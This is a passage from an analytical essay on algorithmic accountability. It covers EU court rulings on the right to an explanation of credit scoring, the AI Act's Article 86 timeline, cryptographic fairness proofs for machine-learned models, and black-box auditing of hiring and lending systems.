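Kroll's argument is a good reply to operators who use opacity as an excuse. If a lender cannot say why it trusts its model, that does not show that the model is beyond understanding, and perhaps the lender should not be using it. The argument is weaker as a claim that people can always understand a system in the sense that matters to them. Kroll concedes that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanically, and that information about a system's design is usually unavailable to the people who need it for review. A refused applicant may also have little use for the design documents, which may show that the model is accurate for most people but not whether the lender got the applicant's case wrong. And if opacity comes from the operator's power, as Kroll says, a right to demand an explanation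 seems a reasonable way to reduce it, although it is not enough on its own.

### What the Court of Justice requires

The EU's highest court has since settled much of the legal dispute, beginning with who makes an automated decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case on credit scoring, that producing a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise a credit agency could say that it only supplied a number, and the lender could say that it didn't know where the number came from. The ruling did not determine what information the person being scored must receive.

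The Court of Justice of the EU addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

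An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained itself adequately. The company gave no further explanation, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided the company had done enough. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get the mathematical formula and the value it assigned to each fact about her. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

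The Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and its result. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. It cannot just send a formula or list every step of the calculation, because most people would understand neither. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

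As the Court now reads the law, Wachter and colleagues were wrong about it, but the Court accepted something very like their counterfactual as one way to comply. Both the judgment and "Accountable Algorithms" treat disclosure of the algorithm as neither always required nor sufficient. The Court was concerned with whether CK could understand and contest the decision, while Kroll and colleagues were concerned with whether anyone could verify it. The judgment cites no scholarship and offers no evidence that either work influenced it.

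The Court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. The disclosure is confidential and is made to settle one person's request, so the ruling does not require anyone to audit the whole scoring system. Authorities can do that under a separate GDPR power to obtain any information they need for their work.

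The Vienna court had also worried that the right would be useless if companies could give false explanations. The Court addressed this concern less fully. CK can check whether the company's data about her are correct, and the company must explain why the score it sent her differed from the one behind the refusal. But the Court did not endorse the expert's list of other people's scores. With that list, CK could have looked for signs that the company treated similar people differently, which is a rough test of procedural regularity. A commitment to the scoring rule and a proof for each score would test it better without exposing anyone's data, but only if the company had built them in before it scored CK.

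The case also counts against Kroll's dismissal of individual explanations. The discrepancy was discovered because one customer asked about a single score, and a review of the company's results for whole groups might well have missed it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and pending changes

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, also contains a right to explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask an organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include most credit scoring. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of a system's output,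 but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not give the person any way to verify the explanation.

It is not clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending regulation, published on July 24, 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, the new date is December 2, 2027, and the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date appears not to have changed. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1, and an organization could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until those rules apply.

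The GDPR may change as well. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that included changes to Article 22. By March 2026, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on October 21, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported a day later that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. Articles 15 and 22 keep the meaning that the Court gave them until those negotiations produce a new law.

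## What working systems and audits show about the article's methods

### Checking a rule that nobody wrote

The article's tools suit the visa lottery because a programmer writes the lottery's rules and a statute specifies what they should be. Kroll and colleagues concede that a machine-learned rule "cannot directly be verified" in the same way (p. 679), because the designer never wrote it down.

"Accountable Algorithms" proposes testing the finished model (pp. 682–683). A public program checks the model for a stated property, and the operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the secret model passes. The article argues that without proof, a company's claims about its algorithm are "just words on paper". The simplest property to test is that the model does not use a certain input, such as race or religion. The article also describes training methods that build in a fairness property, for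 instance by penalizing unfair results while the model learns.

Such a proof covers one version of a model, so the operator must commit to that version and then show that each later decision came from it. Otherwise, the operator could be using a different version. Many US jurisdictions, for example, require certified voting machine software, but according to the article, polling places have often run updated, uncertified versions because of pressure to add features or fix bugs. A model that keeps learning would need a new commitment and a new proof after every change.

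If the test measures how the model treats a sample of people, someone must also choose the sample in advance, preferably someone other than the operator, who could pick people the model treats well.

The definition of fairness is the hardest part to settle. In an example the article takes from Dwork and colleagues, a social network flags accounts with unusual names as fake. This works for most users of European descent, whose names come from a fairly small stock, but it wrongly flags many Native American users, whose cultures often value unique names. The model would pass a test for excluding ethnicity as an input, but it would be fairer if it used ethnicity.

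### A trial on secret court orders

An early test of the general approach involved human decisions. US law enforcement agencies can ask a judge to order a technology company to hand over a user's data. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the user. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests for data from US agencies.

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system in which judges, agencies and companies publish commitments to their secret documents on a shared public record. An agency can then prove, for example, that the account it named to the company is the one the judge approved, without revealing the account. If identifying the order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove only that its request matches one of many orders, which the researchers tested with up to 1,000. Courts can also add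 up their figures without showing them to one another, and in a simulation the central calculation for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds.

The proofs cannot show that the record is complete. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who allegedly forged judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their proposed system, a company would check for a valid signature and a matching commitment before complying, which would make forgery harder. But if an agency and a cooperative company recorded nothing, there would be no proof to check. They acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches real events. The redesigned visa lottery has a similar weakness, since an operator could add invented applicants.

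Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose criticism of secret orders inspired the project, called the system a "proof of concept" in a statement published by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL (2018). The researchers ran it on invented data, so their results show that the cryptography is fast enough for the federal courts but not that the courts would use it. Their paper cites a 2014 paper on surveillance warrants by Kroll, Felten and the cryptographer Dan Boneh, but not "Accountable Algorithms".

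### Proofs about learned models

Boneh is also an author of a system closer to the article's case, in which a secret model makes decisions about people. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give each applicant a certificate along with the decision. The certificate is a number, ε, with this meaning:

*if d(a, b) ≤ ε, then f(a) = f(b)*

Here *a* is the applicant, *b* is any other possible applicant, *f* is the model's decision, and *d* measures how much the two differ, ignoring gender or another protected trait. Everyone within distance ε of the applicant should get the same decision, whatever their gender. This definition is related to the Dwork definition that Kim criticized but stricter, and it also depends on the choice of *d*.

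The value of ε is easy to misread. If a lender ignores gender and requires an income of £45,000, an applicant who earns £44,000 still gets a small ε, because a slightly richer applicant would get a different decision.

The published algorithm also appears to have a gap, because it has no step that compares the decisions across genders. It sets gender to each possible value in turn, measures how far the applicant is from the cutoff for that gender, and reports the smallest distance. The lender from the earlier example requires £45,000 from women and £40,000 from men. A woman who earns £42,000 is £3,000 below the women's cutoff and £2,000 above the men's, so the algorithm would report a margin of £2,000, although a man with her income would have got the loan. The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that the lender ran the algorithm correctly.

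Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, measure fairness between groups. Their starting point is the difference in approval rates:

*Δ = |P(approved | group 0) − P(approved | group 1)|*

For the employer in the earlier example, which hired 14 percent of one group and 6 percent of the other, Δ is 0.08. To prove that Δ is small, Zhang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on it from the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and summary statistics about each group, which might come from a census. This avoids having to prove the model's result for every person in a test sample, which is slow. The table compares the three systems.

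| System | What it proves | Size of the case | Time to make a proof | Size of the proof | Cites the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | Secret documents name the same account | Messages up to 1,232 bytes, no model | Seconds to a couple of minutes | 287 bytes | No |
| Yadav and colleagues | A margin ε for one applicant | About 130 parameters | About 70 seconds on a German credit dataset | 43.5 kilobytes | No |
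| Zhang and colleagues | An upper limit on Δ | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | About 1.2 gigabytes | No |

The increase from 130 parameters to 47 million reflects enormous progress in speed. By the researchers' estimate, an earlier method would have needed 115 days for a model of similar size. But the faster system proves much less. In one test, the true gap was 0.138 and the calculated upper limit was 98.37. For a fairer model, with a gap of 0.007, the limit was 54.79. The gap can never exceed 1, so both limits hold for every possible model and neither shows that the model tested is fair.

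Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose. They suggest using the limits as relative scores to compare models of the same design, and in their tests the fairer models scored better. A court would probably prefer the slower method, which can prove the actual gap on an agreed sample. The slower method took only 40 seconds for a small neural network and a census dataset of about 45,000 people.

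The time and money needed for proofs vary widely with the type of model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs in under a second for models that work on tables of data, as many credit models do, though that is several orders of magnitude slower than running the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) reports that the proofs for one image model cost $2,417.

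Proofs are much harder to produce for large language models. Zhang and colleagues report that one system needed 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions. It proposes running the model in a protected area of a computer chip, which issues a signed statement of what it ran. This takes much less computation, but the public has to trust the chip's maker. The article's approach therefore now looks practical for a modest credit or hiring model, but not yet for a chatbot that screens thousands of applications.

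### Whether the data are real and representative

A fairness proof based on a dataset can mislead if the people in the dataset differ from those the model is later used on. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a system called OATH, in which the operator commits to its model and to the data it will use to adjust and certify the model's fairness. The commitment stops the operator from swapping the data later, but it does not show that the data are representative. OATH partly addresses this by letting an auditor demand proofs about decisions on real customers.

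Using census figures avoids a handpicked sample, but a lender's applicants may differ from the general population. If a bank advertises mainly to wealthy men and to women on low incomes, national averages will be a poor guide to how its model treats the people who apply.

An audit also depends on whether the data are genuine. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* gives the example of a Twitter audit, in which the auditor would need separate evidence that the input data were valid and that the company had prepared them correctly for the model. Other cryptographic methods can prove that a company processed a database as it said it did, but not that the entries were true when someone typed them in or that a supervisor's ratings were free of prejudice. To check those things, someone has to look outside the system, as in the outcome audits that Kim favors.

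### The forecast about software verification

Kroll and colleagues predicted that the cost of fully verified software would probably "drop precipitously in the coming decades" and that industry would adopt it widely (p. 665). That cost was high to begin with. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run), whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Kroll knew the effort involved first-hand, having built a security tool on part of CompCert.

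AI has begun to take over some of this expert work. Galois, a company that specializes in verification, reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs are an ideal task for language models, because a small, trusted checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

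The forecast therefore looks right about the direction and perhaps too cautious about the speed. But it was about fully verified software, and completing proof steps under an expert's guidance is only part of producing it.

Easier verification could help with systems like the visa lottery, because an agency might then be able to prove that an applicant's place in the list never depends on the date of entry. The faulty program of 2011 would have failed to meet that requirement, but somebody would have had to think of the requirement first.

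Cheaper verification does much less for machine learning, because verified software will apply a biased model without error.

### Black-box testing and the access auditors need

The article ranks black-box testing as the least powerful way to understand a system (p. 661). As an example, it cites a study in which changing a user's gender affected the job advertisements they saw. The researchers could show that gender made a difference, but not how, or whether the result would hold beyond their data.

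*AI Auditing and the Access Question*, by Cen and Alur, defends black-box audits while asking how little access an auditor needs. A black-box audit does not require the company to reveal trade secrets. The same test works after the company retrains its model, and is cheap enough to repeat often. In a well-known experiment on human employers, researchers sent out identical résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. An auditor can repeat that experiment thousands of times on hiring software.

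Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor presumes that the company complies with the law, much as a court presumes innocence, then calculates whether the results are strong enough to overturn that presumption. This would give regulators a clear standard of proof, which the article does not offer for its own fairness tests.

They also claim that the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the AI behaves in practice. That is true only if the company answers the auditor with the same model it uses on customers. They compare AI audits with US vehicle testing, including emissions tests, but "Accountable Algorithms" notes in a footnote that Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. With the article's methods, a company that commits to a model before the audit and supplies a proof with each later decision cannot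 show the auditor one model and use another on the public.

The two positions are closer than they appear from the ranking. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that auditors often need other information too. They also discuss a 2024 paper in which Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because the auditor cannot examine a system's components separately, which is much the same reason the article gives.

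The article's ranking is sound for ordinary software, where an expert can read the code and test each part. It is less decisive for machine learning because, as the article says, a reviewer can learn very little about a learned rule from source code (p. 638). Access to the model's parameters helps more, but a reviewer cannot read millions of numbers the way they would read a program.

In 2020 Raji and colleagues published a framework for companies to audit an algorithm throughout its development, before release. Cen and Alur describe the framework as aimed at developers who can see the algorithm's inner workings. It resembles the article's advice to plan for review from the start, but this does not show that the idea came from the article. Under the framework, outsiders have to rely on the company's own account unless someone else can check the records.

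Legislators have mostly chosen audits and written assessments. Canada requires federal institutions to assess automated decision systems before using them, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online services. A proposed US law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would require companies to test their systems and report to the FTC every year. The requirements that Cen and Alur list do not mention commitments or cryptographic proofs, so they provide no evidence that the article's technical proposals influenced these laws.

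New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to have a tool audited for bias before they first use it and every year afterward, and to publish a summary of the audit. As Cen and Alur describe the law, it does not require an employer to prove that the version it audited is the one that screens applicants.
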